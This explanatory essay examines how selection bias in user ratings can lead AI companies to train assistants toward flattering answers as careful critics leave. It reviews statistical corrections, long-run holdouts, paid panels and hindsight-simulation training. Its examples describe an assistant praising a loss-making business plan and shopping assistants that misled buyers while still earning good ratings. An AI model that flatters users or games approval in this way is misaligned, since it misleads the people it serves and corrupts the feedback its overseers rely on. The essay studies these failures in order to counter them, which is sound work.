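The gap between the two kinds of rating can be very large. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* cites one product where 34 per cent of the feedback was positive, but a statistical correction put the share of good answers at 83 per cent. If that correction is right, unhappy users were about nine times as likely to rate as happy ones. The 83 per cent is an estimate, because developers can't determine the true figure from clicks alone. Asking a random sample of users supplies some of the missing information.

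The company should choose people at random first and then choose one of each person's conversations. If it samples conversations directly, someone who talks to the assistant ten times as often gets ten times the weight.

Suppose a company asks 1,000 users for feedback, 300 reply, and 240 of them approve. Approval is 80 per cent among those who replied, but it could be from 24 to 94 per cent among all 1,000. The company then picks 100 of the 700 who didn't reply and tries much harder to reach them, with reminders, phone calls or payment. If 90 answer and 54 of those approve, the best estimate is 60 per cent approval among non-repliers and 66 per cent overall. The overall estimate would be 62 per cent if the last ten all disapproved and 69 per cent if they all approved. Sampling error adds about 7 points either way.

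People also tend to be polite when asked for a rating. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer talked to people who had just used a chatbot and then asked them to rate it. Many gave a perfect 5, but ratings inferred from their interview answers included many more 1s and 2s. Requested ratings may therefore be too high even if everyone replies, so the company should check whether the gap between requested and volunteered ratings changes over time.

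A developer can compare the ratings users volunteer with ratings it requests from a random sample of current users. If critics stay but stop volunteering ratings, approval will rise in the volunteered ratings while it stays flat in the requested ones. If critics leave, approval will rise in both, because a sample of current users doesn't include them.

### Asking the people who left

Xiu and colleagues calculated that surveying only active users can make 60 per cent satisfaction look like 68 per cent. They recommend sampling from a fuller list of users, ideally everyone who has used the product. They also suggest sampling separately by how often people use it, what they use it for and how complex their requests are, so that a large group of routine users doesn't outweigh the others.

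In the worked example, this would expose the problem quickly. Of the 369 people who left in the first two months, 77 per cent approve of the accurate answer A and 29 per cent approve of B. Of the people who remain, 66 per cent approve of A and 70 per cent approve of B. About 50 replies from leavers would be enough to show a gap this large, though the gap in a real product would probably be smaller.

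Former users who answer a company's survey may not be typical of everyone who left. Some will respond because they are angry and want to be heard, others because they like the product and want to help. They may also misremember why they left, or blame the price when the AI's answers had made the product seem not worth paying for. Asking them to judge a pair of the AI's answers again avoids some of these problems because it doesn't depend on their memory.

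A company can also study former users without contacting them. Experts can score the last few answers each former user received, mixed with answers given to similar users who stayed, without knowing which are which. If the former users received worse answers, that would suggest that poor quality drove them away. Nam and colleagues did a simpler version of this check when they found a link between negative messages and not returning. But their method measured only mood, and they point out that someone can be frustrated by a correct answer or pleased with one that contains a subtle mistake.

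### A fixed panel and blind experts

A company can keep user departures from skewing its feedback by asking the same people to judge every new version. It would recruit a panel with known proportions of careful and credulous people, pay them to stay, and keep their ratings out of training. It would also have experts score a random sample of answers without telling them which model wrote each answer or whether the user liked it.

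Combined with the two kinds of user ratings, these measures can separate explanations that look the same in the thumbs data.

| What happened | Volunteered ratings | Requested ratings from current users | Fixed panel | Blind experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers improved | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| Critics stayed but stopped rating | Rise | Flat | Flat | Flat |
| Critics left | Rise | Rise | Flat or fall | Flat or fall |
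| Answers became more persuasive but no better | Rise | Rise | Rise | Flat or fall |

The third row shows the pattern to watch for, which the worked example would produce. Several of these things may happen at once, in which case the table helps only with the largest.

Panels lose members too. *The Online Laboratory* (2010), a guide to running experiments on the internet, warns that two groups with equal drop-out may still have lost different kinds of people. It suggests that researchers either record everyone who arrives and test whether drop-out looks random, or keep drop-out close to zero. They can do the latter, for example, by having people complete an initial task before the groups diverge and making them lose something if they quit after that. A year-end bonus would serve the same purpose for a panel.

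A panel that never changes also becomes less like the public. Its members get used to the assistant's habits and may learn to spot flattery that newcomers would miss. If the company replaced a fifth of the panel every few months, it could measure this change by comparing new members with those who stayed.

Experts have a different weakness: they judge the answer, not what the user does with it. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a condition and decide what care to seek. The models did well on their own, but people using them did no better than people using their ordinary resources. Experts could score such answers highly without noticing that users weren't benefiting.

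### Why an ordinary A/B test can miss the problem

A/B tests can have selection bias even though they assign versions to users at random, because they include only people who turn up during the test. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who each have a 50 per cent chance of visiting on a given day. A one-day test would reach about 150 people, and two thirds of them would be daily visitors.

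Running the test for longer reduces the bias, but often slowly. If many people hardly ever visit, which Wang and colleagues say is common, doubling the length of the test only halves the bias.

This could let the flattering answer win before anyone has left. Suppose careful users open the assistant on one day in ten and credulous users on five days in ten, and each person who uses it during the test gets one vote. In a three-day test, careful users make up 24 per cent of voters, and B wins by 73 per cent to 65. In a two-week test, they make up 44 per cent, and A wins by 69 to 60. If the company instead counts one vote for each day a person visits, careful users supply one vote in six however long the test lasts, and B always wins by 78 to 63.

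Wang and colleagues propose a correction that recalculates the result with each day left out in turn, then uses the differences to estimate the result of a much longer test. In a simulated two-week test, the correction reduced the error from about 7 per cent of the true effect to less than 1 per cent. When the change being tested also had a novelty effect that wore off, the error fell from 11 to 4 per cent.

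The correction assumes that the change being tested doesn't affect how often people visit, and an answer that drives away careful users breaks that assumption. Wang and colleagues advise checking the assumption by comparing the average number of active days in the two groups. That check can miss a change in which users visit. If careful users who visited one day in ten stopped coming, and an equal number of credulous users went from five days in ten to six, the average would stay the same.

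Short tests also end before many people have left. In the worked example, only about 56 of the 500 careful users who receive B would leave in the first week. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) points out that a search engine with worse results can look more popular at first because people have to search again, but more of them eventually give up on it.

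Extending the test creates other problems. Those listed by Dmitriev and colleagues include survivorship bias and lost browser cookies, which make a returning visitor look like a new one. A company that compared only the people still active after six months would reproduce the selection bias it was trying to detect. It needs to count everyone it originally assigned, including those who left.

### Holding some users back for years

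A long-run holdout is a randomly chosen group that a company exempts from a change for months or years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), several of whom work for Facebook's owner, Meta, report in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook has kept one since 2013. Facebook assigns people to the group at random when they sign up, and by 2022 it contained 0.5 per cent of users, who saw almost no advertisements.

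Long tests can give very different results from short ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which the music service Pandora gave listeners different numbers of advertisements for 21 months. The effect on listening was three times as large as a one-month test would have shown.

Facebook's holdout also shows how a survey can undo the benefit of random assignment. The researchers asked 53,166 people how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a month. The median was $31.95 for people without advertisements and $31.04 for people with them, not a significant difference. But the researchers weighted the answers to represent people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days. The survey can't show whether advertisements had driven away the people who hated them most. If that happened, the survey would have missed those people, and the two groups would have looked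 more alike than they should.

An AI company could keep a holdout group of similar users whose assistant is never trained or selected using user ratings. That assistant would need the main product's other improvements, or people might leave because it was out of date. If the company also tested how careful users were when they signed up, it could calculate $D$, the extra leaving among careful users, as in the experiment proposed earlier, with the holdout group's assistant replacing the plain one. A clearly positive $D$ would be strong evidence that training on feedback was driving out critics.

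After a year, the company could ask everyone it had assigned to the two groups, including those who had left, to judge the same set of answers. It could compare the full groups to learn whether the two products had changed people's opinions, then repeat the comparison with only the people still active to learn how far departures had changed the feedback.

This would be expensive, since the company would have to maintain two versions of every model, and it would miss people who never signed up. A cheaper approach is to use long experiments to find early signs that predict who will leave. Researchers at Google did something similar for search ads in *Focus on the Long-Term*, using short-term measurements to predict changes in people's willingness to click. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, say that much of the method could be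 used to study long-term changes in how often people visit a website.

### Results that would count against the loop

If careful users left no faster than others, or if newcomers replaced the careful users who left, that would suggest that a company's feedback was not coming from a narrowing group. So would finding that people who had left judged the answers much as current users do. If approval rose on the fixed panel and among experts judging blind as well as among users, that would also suggest that the answers had improved.

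Changes in what people ask about are weaker evidence of whether the group is narrowing. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* proposes an alarm that goes off when the mix of topics shifts, but the alarm's error rate is untested. One example suggests that false alarms would be common. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because some students were on holiday.

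Some figures in the same report seem to be evidence against the loop. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely than newer users to refine their work with Claude and less likely to hand a task over completely. Their conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kinds of task. If Claude had been losing its more demanding users, we might expect its long-standing users to look less engaged than newcomers.

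However, Anthropic acknowledges that it did not observe people who signed up a year earlier and have since stopped using Claude. If people with unsuccessful conversations tend to quit, the remaining users will have a higher success rate even if nobody gets better at using Claude. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, and a successful conversation doesn't show that the user was careful.

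Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones in its work on fluency, but that comparison would mix the effects of learning with the effects of some users leaving. A better one would take everyone who signed up in the same month and compare how those who later left and those who stayed behaved in their first month. If the leavers had questioned Claude's reasoning and checked its facts more often then, on the same kinds of task, Claude would be losing some of its more careful users. If they had done so equally often or less, the first link in the loop would look weak for Claude.

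## Can feedback already collected be reweighted to undo the bias?

A company that has lost many of its careful users can give extra weight to the ones who remain. Survey statisticians have long corrected unbalanced samples this way. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general method, now called inverse-propensity weighting, in 1952. A person's propensity is the probability that their judgement appears in the data. The company divides each judgement by that probability, so someone with a one-in-four chance counts as four people.

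If $N$ people used the product at launch, $y_i$ is 1 when person $i$ approves of an answer and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is that person's propensity, the corrected approval rate is

$$\hat{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{judges}} \frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

In the example with 1,000 users, a careful user has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 chance of remaining after two months, and a credulous user has a 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 chance. Their weights are therefore 1/0.36, or 2.8, and 1/0.9025, or 1.1. The 36 remaining careful users who approve of the flattering answer B count as 100 people, and the 406 remaining credulous users who approve of it count as 450, for a total of 550 of the original 1,000, or 55 per cent. The same calculation gives 70 per cent for the accurate answer A, so A now leads, whereas B led by 70 per cent to 66 before weighting.

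To reweight the feedback, the company has to know which users are careful, ideally from a test they took when they signed up. It also has to assume that the careful users who stayed judge answers as the ones who left would. If only the more tolerant careful users stayed, and 40 per cent of them approve of B, the weighted figure for B would be 65 per cent instead of 55, because the company would be using tolerant users to represent the ones the flattery drove away.

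Reweighting the feedback recovers the preferences of the original audience, which may not have preferred the better answer. If only a quarter of the users at launch had been careful, B would have won from the start, and it would still win with perfect weights.

### Running out of people to weight

In *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016), Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied inverse-propensity weighting to recommender systems. They assume that every propensity is above zero, so any rating could in principle appear. This overlap condition fails completely when the last careful user leaves.

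The estimate becomes unreliable long before that. Survey statisticians use $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight on judgement $i$, to work out how many equally weighted judgements would give about the same precision. The table applies this formula to the example, assuming the company asks everyone who remains.

| Months after launch | Careful users left | Weight on each | All users left | Equivalent number of judgements |
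|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 2.8 | 631 | 515 |
| 4 | 65 | 7.7 | 472 | 224 |
| 6 | 23 | 21 | 391 | 88 |
| 10 | 3 | 165 | 302 | 12 |

By month ten the company would be asking 302 people and getting about as much precision as it would from 12.

Voluntary ratings make this much worse. If 3 per cent of the remaining users rate the answer, there is about a nine in ten chance that none of the three careful users does. The credulous users supply about nine ratings. Suppose eight of those approve of B, and the company divides by the total weight instead of by $N$ (a common way to steady the estimate). With no ratings from careful users, it gets 89 per cent approval, when the true figure is 55. If one careful user does rate the answer, that rating has a weight of about 5,500, and the estimate becomes 7 per cent if it is a thumbs down or 99 per cent if it is a thumbs up.

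A large company would have longer to act. With 100 million users in the same proportions, it would still get about 9,000 ratings from careful users in month ten, and that number wouldn't fall below one until month 28. New users also help. If 100 careful and 100 credulous people join every month in the example, careful users settle at one ninth of the total, so there are always some ratings from them to reweight. But a product with plenty of careful users can still have almost none left on a particular topic, such as business advice.

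Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. If the company caps each weight at 20 in month ten, careful users make up only 11 per cent of the weighted total, and B wins 82 to 62.

Xiu and colleagues dealt with a similar problem when they compared voice-assistant users who had received helpful and unhelpful answers. Inverse-propensity weights become extreme for people who were almost certain to end up in one of the groups, so the researchers also used "overlap weights", which give more weight to people who could plausibly have been in either. These weights change the population that the result describes. That suited their study, but a company using them to learn what its departed critics think would give those critics very little weight.

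Once no careful users are left, the company knows only what the credulous half of its original users think. Since 90 per cent of them approve of B, approval among all the original users could be from 45 to 95 per cent. For A, the range is 30 to 80 per cent. Reweighting cannot narrow these ranges, because there are no judgements from careful users to weight. The worst-case training that Hashimoto and colleagues proposed has the same limit.

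### Correcting by group

Post-stratification makes a similar correction without estimating anyone's chance of appearing. The company sorts people into groups, averages the ratings within each group, and then combines those averages, weighting each by the group's known share of the whole population. Twenty per cent of careful users and 90 per cent of credulous users approve of B, so with equal shares its estimated approval is again 55 per cent.

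The key assumption is that, within each group, the people who rated are like the people who didn't. As before, grouping users by country would not help. If a test of carefulness misclassified one user in five, the corrected figures in month two would be 67 per cent for A and 65 per cent for B. The company would choose the right answer, but the gap is so small that ordinary sampling error could easily reverse the result.

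### When the reason for silence is hidden

The economist James Heckman's 1979 selection model is meant for cases where nobody recorded the trait that matters. The standard example is wages, which economists can observe only for people who have jobs. The model uses one equation for who appears in the data and another for the outcome, and it allows the same unrecorded trait to affect both. For instance, Ruth's carefulness made her more likely both to dislike the praise for the meal-delivery plan and to cancel.

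Suppose a company gives a random half of its users a more prominent rating button. With the ordinary button, 3 per cent of users rate and 80 per cent of them approve. With the prominent one, 9 per cent rate and 77 per cent approve. In a simple version of Heckman's model,

$$\text{approval among raters} = \mu + c\,\lambda(p),$$

where $\mu$ is approval among everyone, $p$ is the share who rate, and $c$ measures how strongly the hidden trait links rating to approving. If the hidden traits follow a bell curve, $\lambda$ is about 2.27 when 3 per cent rate and 1.80 when 9 per cent do. Solving the two equations gives a true approval rate of about 65 per cent.

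That figure depends heavily on assuming a bell curve. If all the remaining silent users resembled the extra people who responded to the prominent button, true approval would be about 76 per cent. If approval instead fell in a straight line as more people rated, it would be about 32 per cent. Ratings from 9 per cent of users can't show which assumption is right.

The model also needs something that changes who gives feedback without changing what they think of the answers. A more prominent feedback button might do this for current users, but people who have left won't see it. To study departures, the company could give a discount to randomly chosen users, which might keep some who would otherwise have quit. This works only if paying less doesn't make them judge the answers more kindly.

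### Weighting and predicting together

Doubly robust estimation combines weights with predictions. The company predicts how everyone would have rated an answer, then uses the ratings it has to correct the predictions. If $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the predicted rating for person $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{everyone}} \hat{\mu}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judges}} \frac{y_i-\hat{\mu}_i}{p_i}.$$

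Suppose that in month two the company has the right weights but predicts 70 per cent approval of B for every user. The prediction is 50 points too high for careful users and 20 too low for credulous ones. When the weights restore the two groups to equal halves, the predictions are 15 points too high on average, so the corrected estimate is 55. If the predictions are right for each group but the company weights everyone equally, there are no errors to correct on average, and the estimate is again 55. But if the company can't tell careful users from credulous ones, both the predictions and the weights are wrong, and the estimate stays at 70.

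Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapted doubly robust estimation to measure how good an AI system's answers are. To improve the predictions of people's ratings, they ask a language model to rate each answer as a person with a particular background might. They count paid raters who fail attention checks or give up partway as missing data, so their framework could cover a careful rater who quits. In tests on one artificial dataset and two partly artificial ones, their estimates remained reliable under stronger sampling bias than existing methods could handle.

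The method assumes that the recorded facts about raters and answers are enough to explain how people rate. That assumption is probably false if a company knows only its users' ages and countries. Asking a language model to play a careful user might help, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that AI judges often miss the faults users complain about. And if no careful users have rated anything, there are no real ratings to correct the model's predictions of how careful users would rate.

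### What the ratings show without assumptions

All these corrections rely on some assumption about the people who didn't rate. Without one, ratings barely narrow down the true approval rate. Suppose users rate 2 per cent of conversations, and 80 per cent of those ratings are positive. True approval could be as low as 1.6 per cent, if users disliked all the other conversations, or as high as 99.6 per cent, if they liked them all.

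If users rate a share $r$ of conversations and a share $u$ of those ratings are positive, true approval lies between $ru$ and $ru + 1 - r$. The width of this range, $1 - r$, depends only on the response rate, so it would be the same for a company with a billion conversations as for one with a thousand if both had ratings on 2 per cent of them.

The extremes are unrealistic, so a company might reasonably assume that dissatisfied people are between a third and three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. The range then shrinks to between 57 and 92 per cent. That may be narrow enough to rule out a disaster, but it is usually too wide for choosing between two versions of an assistant. The lower limit also has to allow for people who have left, since dissatisfied people who quit are less likely to appear in the ratings.

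### Cisco's simulation

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, by Andrea Morandi and Mahesh Viswanathan of Cisco, tested several corrections on data where the correct result was known. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored four models' answers to each prompt. They counted answers scoring 7 or more out of 10 as good, which was 62.5 per cent of them. They then hid the scores and simulated users who rated only some of the answers.

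The simulated users rated between 2 and 12 per cent of the good answers, depending on the topic. In most versions of the simulation, they rated a larger share of the bad answers. The table shows the error, in percentage points, in each method's estimate of the share of good answers as the researchers raised the maximum ratio between these two response rates.

| Maximum ratio, bad to good | Plain average of ratings | Inverse-propensity weighting by topic | Model with outside knowledge of response rates |
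|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3:1 | 18 | 12 | 4 |
| 10:1 | 36 | 25 | 8 |
| 30:1 | 43 | 31 | 13 |

The paper's abstract gives the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results give 2.5 at the low end, so the 25 is probably missing a decimal point. The model with outside knowledge was off by 4 to 13 points. It was much more accurate than the plain average when the bias was strong, but less accurate when good and bad answers were equally likely to draw ratings, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there.

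At the 10:1 setting, four other models without this outside knowledge missed by 22 to 33 points. Morandi and Viswanathan explain that for each topic, the company knows only the numbers of thumbs up and thumbs down, but needs to know three things: the share of good answers, how often users rate a good answer, and how often they rate a bad one. Suppose 1,000 conversations produce 50 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. The same counts could arise if half the answers were good and users rated 10 per cent of each kind, or if 800 were good and users rated 6.25 per cent of the good ones and 25 per cent of the bad ones.

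For the same reason, a company can't choose a correction by checking how well it fits the ratings. The basic topic model in the study fitted the simulated ratings about as well as the successful one but missed the true quality by 26 points. In 50 repeated simulations, the basic model's 95 per cent intervals never contained the true figure. The successful model's intervals always did, but they were typically about 40 points wide.

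### Where the outside knowledge comes from

The successful model started from loose guesses that users rate about 7 per cent of good answers and are 2.5 times as likely to rate bad ones. The simulation's average rate was exactly 7 per cent, so the test shows how well the method can work with a good guess. A real company's guess might be much worse.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a company can get these numbers from its own dashboard. In their example, 5 per cent of conversations get a thumbs up and 10 per cent get a thumbs down. If half the answers are good, users must be rating 10 per cent of good answers and 20 per cent of bad ones. They say this reasoning isn't circular, because the implied ratio changes only moderately as the assumed share of good answers varies from 30 to 70 per cent, and the model treats the guesses as rough.

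But if 5 per cent of conversations get a thumbs up and users rate 10 per cent of good answers, then half the answers are good, which is what the company already assumed. The data could move the estimate away from one half only to the extent that topics differ. The range of 30 to 70 per cent for the share of good answers also excludes the paper's own field example, where the corrected share is 83 per cent. At that level, the same dashboard figures would mean that users are nearly ten times as likely to rate bad answers as good ones. Asking randomly chosen users for ratings would be a much better way to get these numbers.

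The paper's claim that the guesses carry over to new versions of a model, as long as the rating buttons stay the same, is also doubtful when critics leave. Suppose 60 per cent of all users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are 2.5 times as likely to rate. If half the dissatisfied users then quit, thumbs up make up 55 per cent of the ratings, slightly below the true 60 per cent. A company that still used the old ratio of 2.5 would adjust this to 75 per cent, roughly tripling the error, because the ratio doesn't account for the dissatisfied users who left.

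The field example, with its correction from 34 to 83 per cent, comes from *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025), an earlier work by one of the same researchers. It is a defensive publication, which companies release to stop others from patenting an idea. The Cisco paper says that the earlier system's core method was the basic topic model, whose intervals never contained the truth in the 50 simulations. If the 83 per cent came from that model, it is weak evidence of how good the answers were.

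In the simulation, every user who rated an answer judged it correctly, so the study tested corrections for missing ratings but not for mistaken ones from people like Dan, who click thumbs up on a bad answer.

### From a better estimate to a better model

Cisco's method corrects a company's estimate of quality for the whole product and for each topic, which could show that its ratings are too harsh or too generous. It doesn't change the individual ratings used for training, so it doesn't change what a model learns. To correct training, a developer has to weight individual examples so that the model is penalised more for getting an underrepresented judgement wrong.

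Schnabel and colleagues did both for recommender systems, where people tend to rate what they like and skip what they don't. They first tested whether weighting could identify the better of two systems for predicting film ratings. One system predicted five stars for some films that users would have given one star. The other predicted five stars for the same number of films that users would have given four. Averaged across all films, the first system's error was 0.102 stars and the second's was 0.026.

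When the researchers revealed only 5 per cent of the ratings, mostly favourable ones, the plain average put the worse system's error at 0.011 and the better system's at 0.173, so the worse system appeared far better. Its largest errors were on films that people rarely rated. Inverse-propensity weighting recovered the true errors almost exactly, but in this test the researchers knew the propensities because they had set them.

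They then trained recommenders on real ratings, where they had to estimate the propensities. One dataset contained over 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen themselves, plus ratings of randomly picked songs for testing. Weighting the training examples cut the squared error on the random songs from 1.891 to 0.989. In a smaller dataset, 290 people rated coats from an online shop, and weighting cut the error from 1.202 to 1.093.

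For the songs, the researchers estimated the propensities using 5 per cent of the randomly picked ratings, or about 2,700. For the coats, they used only facts about the shoppers and the coats. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the larger improvement for the songs can't be credited to the random ratings alone, but the song result shows how useful even a small random sample can be. Schnabel and colleagues also found that weighting with rough propensities beat the unweighted method in their simulations.

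### Learning from clicks and copies

Researchers have begun to use similar corrections to train reward models for language models. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues learn from what users do, such as clicking, copying or upvoting an answer, rather than from paid comparisons. They call this "observational reward modeling". Their method gives more weight to examples that users were unlikely to react to, and separately corrects for mistaken feedback. They report improvements of 49.2 per cent on WildGuardMix and 32.7 per cent on HarmBench, two safety tests.

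Copying is harder to interpret than a thumbs up or thumbs down, because someone who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it. For example, people often copy a useful fact into a document but rarely copy a friendly chat. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains two predictors together, one for whether the user liked an answer and one for whether they would copy an answer they liked. An answer that nobody copied counts partly as liked and partly as disliked, in proportions that depend on both predictions.

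They simulated copying on three public datasets that already contained quality or safety labels, then tested how well the reward models recovered those labels. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of the variation in the labels that a model explains.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| The same, with inverse-propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
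| The researchers' full method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Weighting alone helped a little on one dataset, made almost no difference on another, and made results worse on the third. It still treated every uncopied answer as disliked, so it gave some wrong labels more weight. Wang and colleagues also trained safer models using the safety reward model from the full method. One scored 0.93 on HarmBench, compared with 0.84 when trained with the uncorrected reward model.

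The researchers prove that their method is unbiased if it correctly estimates both the chance that a user liked an answer and the chance that they would act on it. These are hard to estimate separately. If users copy a certain kind of answer 10 per cent of the time, 20 per cent of them might like it and half of those copy it, or all of them might like it and a tenth copy it. Copying data alone can't distinguish these cases, just as counts of thumbs couldn't in Cisco's simulation, so the method has to rely on patterns across different answers.

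The method also uses only the prompt and the answer to estimate how likely the answer is to be copied. It can adjust for a friendly chat that few people would copy, but it uses no information about the user, so it can't adjust for the loss of people like Ruth. It also assumes that anyone who copies an answer liked it for good reason. If Dan copied the praise for his meal-delivery plan into an email to investors, the reward model would learn that the praise was a good answer.

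## How could feedback be gathered and used so that critics still count?

A company can reweight only the judgements it has collected. For the views of people like Ruth to count, it has to keep collecting their opinions after they would otherwise have quit, or make its decisions depend less on the people who remain.

### Paying a panel to stay

A standing panel is the most direct remedy. It works like the fixed panel that can detect a narrowing audience, except that the company also uses its verdicts to guide training and release decisions. It should draw on the whole population the company wants to serve, including former users and people who never signed up. Paying members to stay keeps critics from leaving, and asking all of them for a verdict keeps the feedback from coming only from people who volunteer it.

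In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested something close to this with existing data. From the 1,394 raters in the PRISM dataset, they drew a panel of 145 by a lottery that made it resemble American adults in seven respects, including age, gender, religion and education. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on the panel's choices and another on the choices of all 1,394 raters. GPT-5.2 then ranked the copies' answers against 75 principles from a representative group of about 1,000 Americans. It ranked the panel's copy higher 61.8 per cent of the time.

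A third copy learned from all the raters, each weighted by their chance of being picked for the panel. It beat the unweighted copy only 52.0 per cent of the time. It is odd that the panel's copy did so much better, because Sana and colleagues prove that this weighting gives the same training objective as a panel does, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. They drew only one panel, so its result may have been luck. The panel's copy also went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the unweighted copy went through 57,750 comparisons twice. Shortening the panel's training didn't change the ranking, but the experiment is still weak evidence that panels beat weighting by so much.

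The quotas were also demographic, so a panel could match the country on age and religion and still contain few people who would do the sums Ruth did. To keep critics, a company would need to test candidates on answers with known errors and replace each careful member who leaves with another careful one.

Raters who are paid a fixed sum per comparison earn less per hour when they check facts. Paying them $30 an hour would remove that penalty. A careful comparison that takes four minutes would cost $2, which is within Lambert's estimate for a human label. A thousand members working four hours a month would produce 60,000 comparisons a month for $120,000, plus any bonus for staying the year. Someone would still have to test whether this pay retains careful members or just slow ones.

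The panel also has to be able to change the company's decisions. In the worked example, the company kept choosing the flattering answer when the panel had only a small share of the weight. A safer rule is to keep the two results separate and require a new version to win with both groups.

### Making complaints easier to send and harder to lose

An easier remedy is to get more feedback from critics who still use the product. For *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), researchers at the online marketplace eBay asked users and staff about feedback forms. Staff thought a label such as "provide helpful feedback" might imply that only some feedback was welcome, and that a promise to improve the model offered the user nothing. Most users liked a brief thank-you message, and several said it suggested the company would take their feedback seriously. These are opinions about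 wording, so a company would have to test whether a different label brings in more complaints.

A company can also look for complaints that users make in conversation without pressing a feedback button. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read users' responses, identify when a model has done something wrong, and diagnose the fault. This would catch someone who typed "but each delivery loses money", though it would miss Ruth, who closed the window without typing anything.

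Even when critics give feedback, a company can lose their opinions when it combines the scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes the labels in HelpSteer2, a public set of rated answers, as the rounded average of the scores from the three annotators who agreed most. Suppose three of five annotators give an answer 4 and the two who spotted an error give it 1. The label is 4, although the average of all five scores is 2.8. The company can keep the individual scores at almost no cost and use them to send answers that annotators disagree on to an expert.

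### Rating an answer after seeing what it led to

Dan approves of the praise for his plan because he expects the business to make money. If he rated the answer after a year of losses, he would probably agree with Ruth. Delayed feedback can therefore make credulous users' approval depend on whether an answer was right, though it doesn't keep critics from leaving.

After a year's wait, many of the critics will have gone. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, avoids the wait by simulating the consequences. After a conversation, a second model predicts what the user would do next and how it would turn out, and the evaluator sees this before giving feedback.

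The difference from ordinary RLHF lies in whose beliefs about the world go into the rating. In simplified form,

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b^H}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^W}[U(s)],$$

where $U(s)$ is how well things go for the user if the world is in state $s$, $b^H$ is what the person believes after talking to the assistant, and $P^W$ is what the simulator believes. Say a profitable business is worth 1 to Dan and a loss-making one −1. After the praise he thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of profit, so he values the advice at 0.8. A simulator that never saw the praise might put his chance at 10 per cent, which gives −0.8. The assistant can raise the first number by talking Dan into optimism, but it can't change the second that way.

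Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants with and without simulated outcomes and tested them with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only by asking the assistant. They rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement and could return it. Everyone then rated the assistant again.

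| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people liked the two assistants about equally, though one was misleading customers. A similar shift would occur in the worked example if learning the outcome cut credulous users' approval of the flattering answer B from 90 per cent to below 60 and left their approval of A at 60. Both kinds of user would then prefer A, so A would win whatever mix of users stayed.

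The shopping task suits the method unusually well because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. A simulator for business advice would have to detect that each delivery costs more than the customer pays. Liang and colleagues point out that the assistant has no incentive to distort a simulator's errors if those errors don't depend on its answers. The errors can still do damage, because a simulator that wrongly predicted Dan would prosper would reward the praise every time. The training feedback also came from a language model standing in for users, so the study shows that people preferred the resulting assistant in hindsight, not that human raters would give good training feedback after reading simulated outcomes.

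*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared people's ratings of chatbot conversations before and after real consequences. Eight people installed a browser extension that asked them for ratings and asked again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. Accuracy ratings changed in 23 cases and fell in 20, but only the change in trust was statistically significant.

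Missing feedback was a problem again with the second rating, which only 71 of 182 conversations received, even though participants were paid between $40 and $100. An email triggers the second question, so someone who books a trip is asked after the confirmation arrives, but someone who sees that the advice is bad and does nothing may never be asked. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also had no group that skipped the first rating, and one participant said the repeated questions had made them notice how affirming the chatbot was, so the questions themselves may have caused some of the fall in trust.

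Outcomes can also mislead when luck is involved. Suppose an assistant correctly tells 100 people that their ventures each have a 70 per cent chance of success. About 30 will fail, and some of those people will blame the advice. A company that trained on their regret without counting the people who succeeded could end up with an assistant that discourages every risk.

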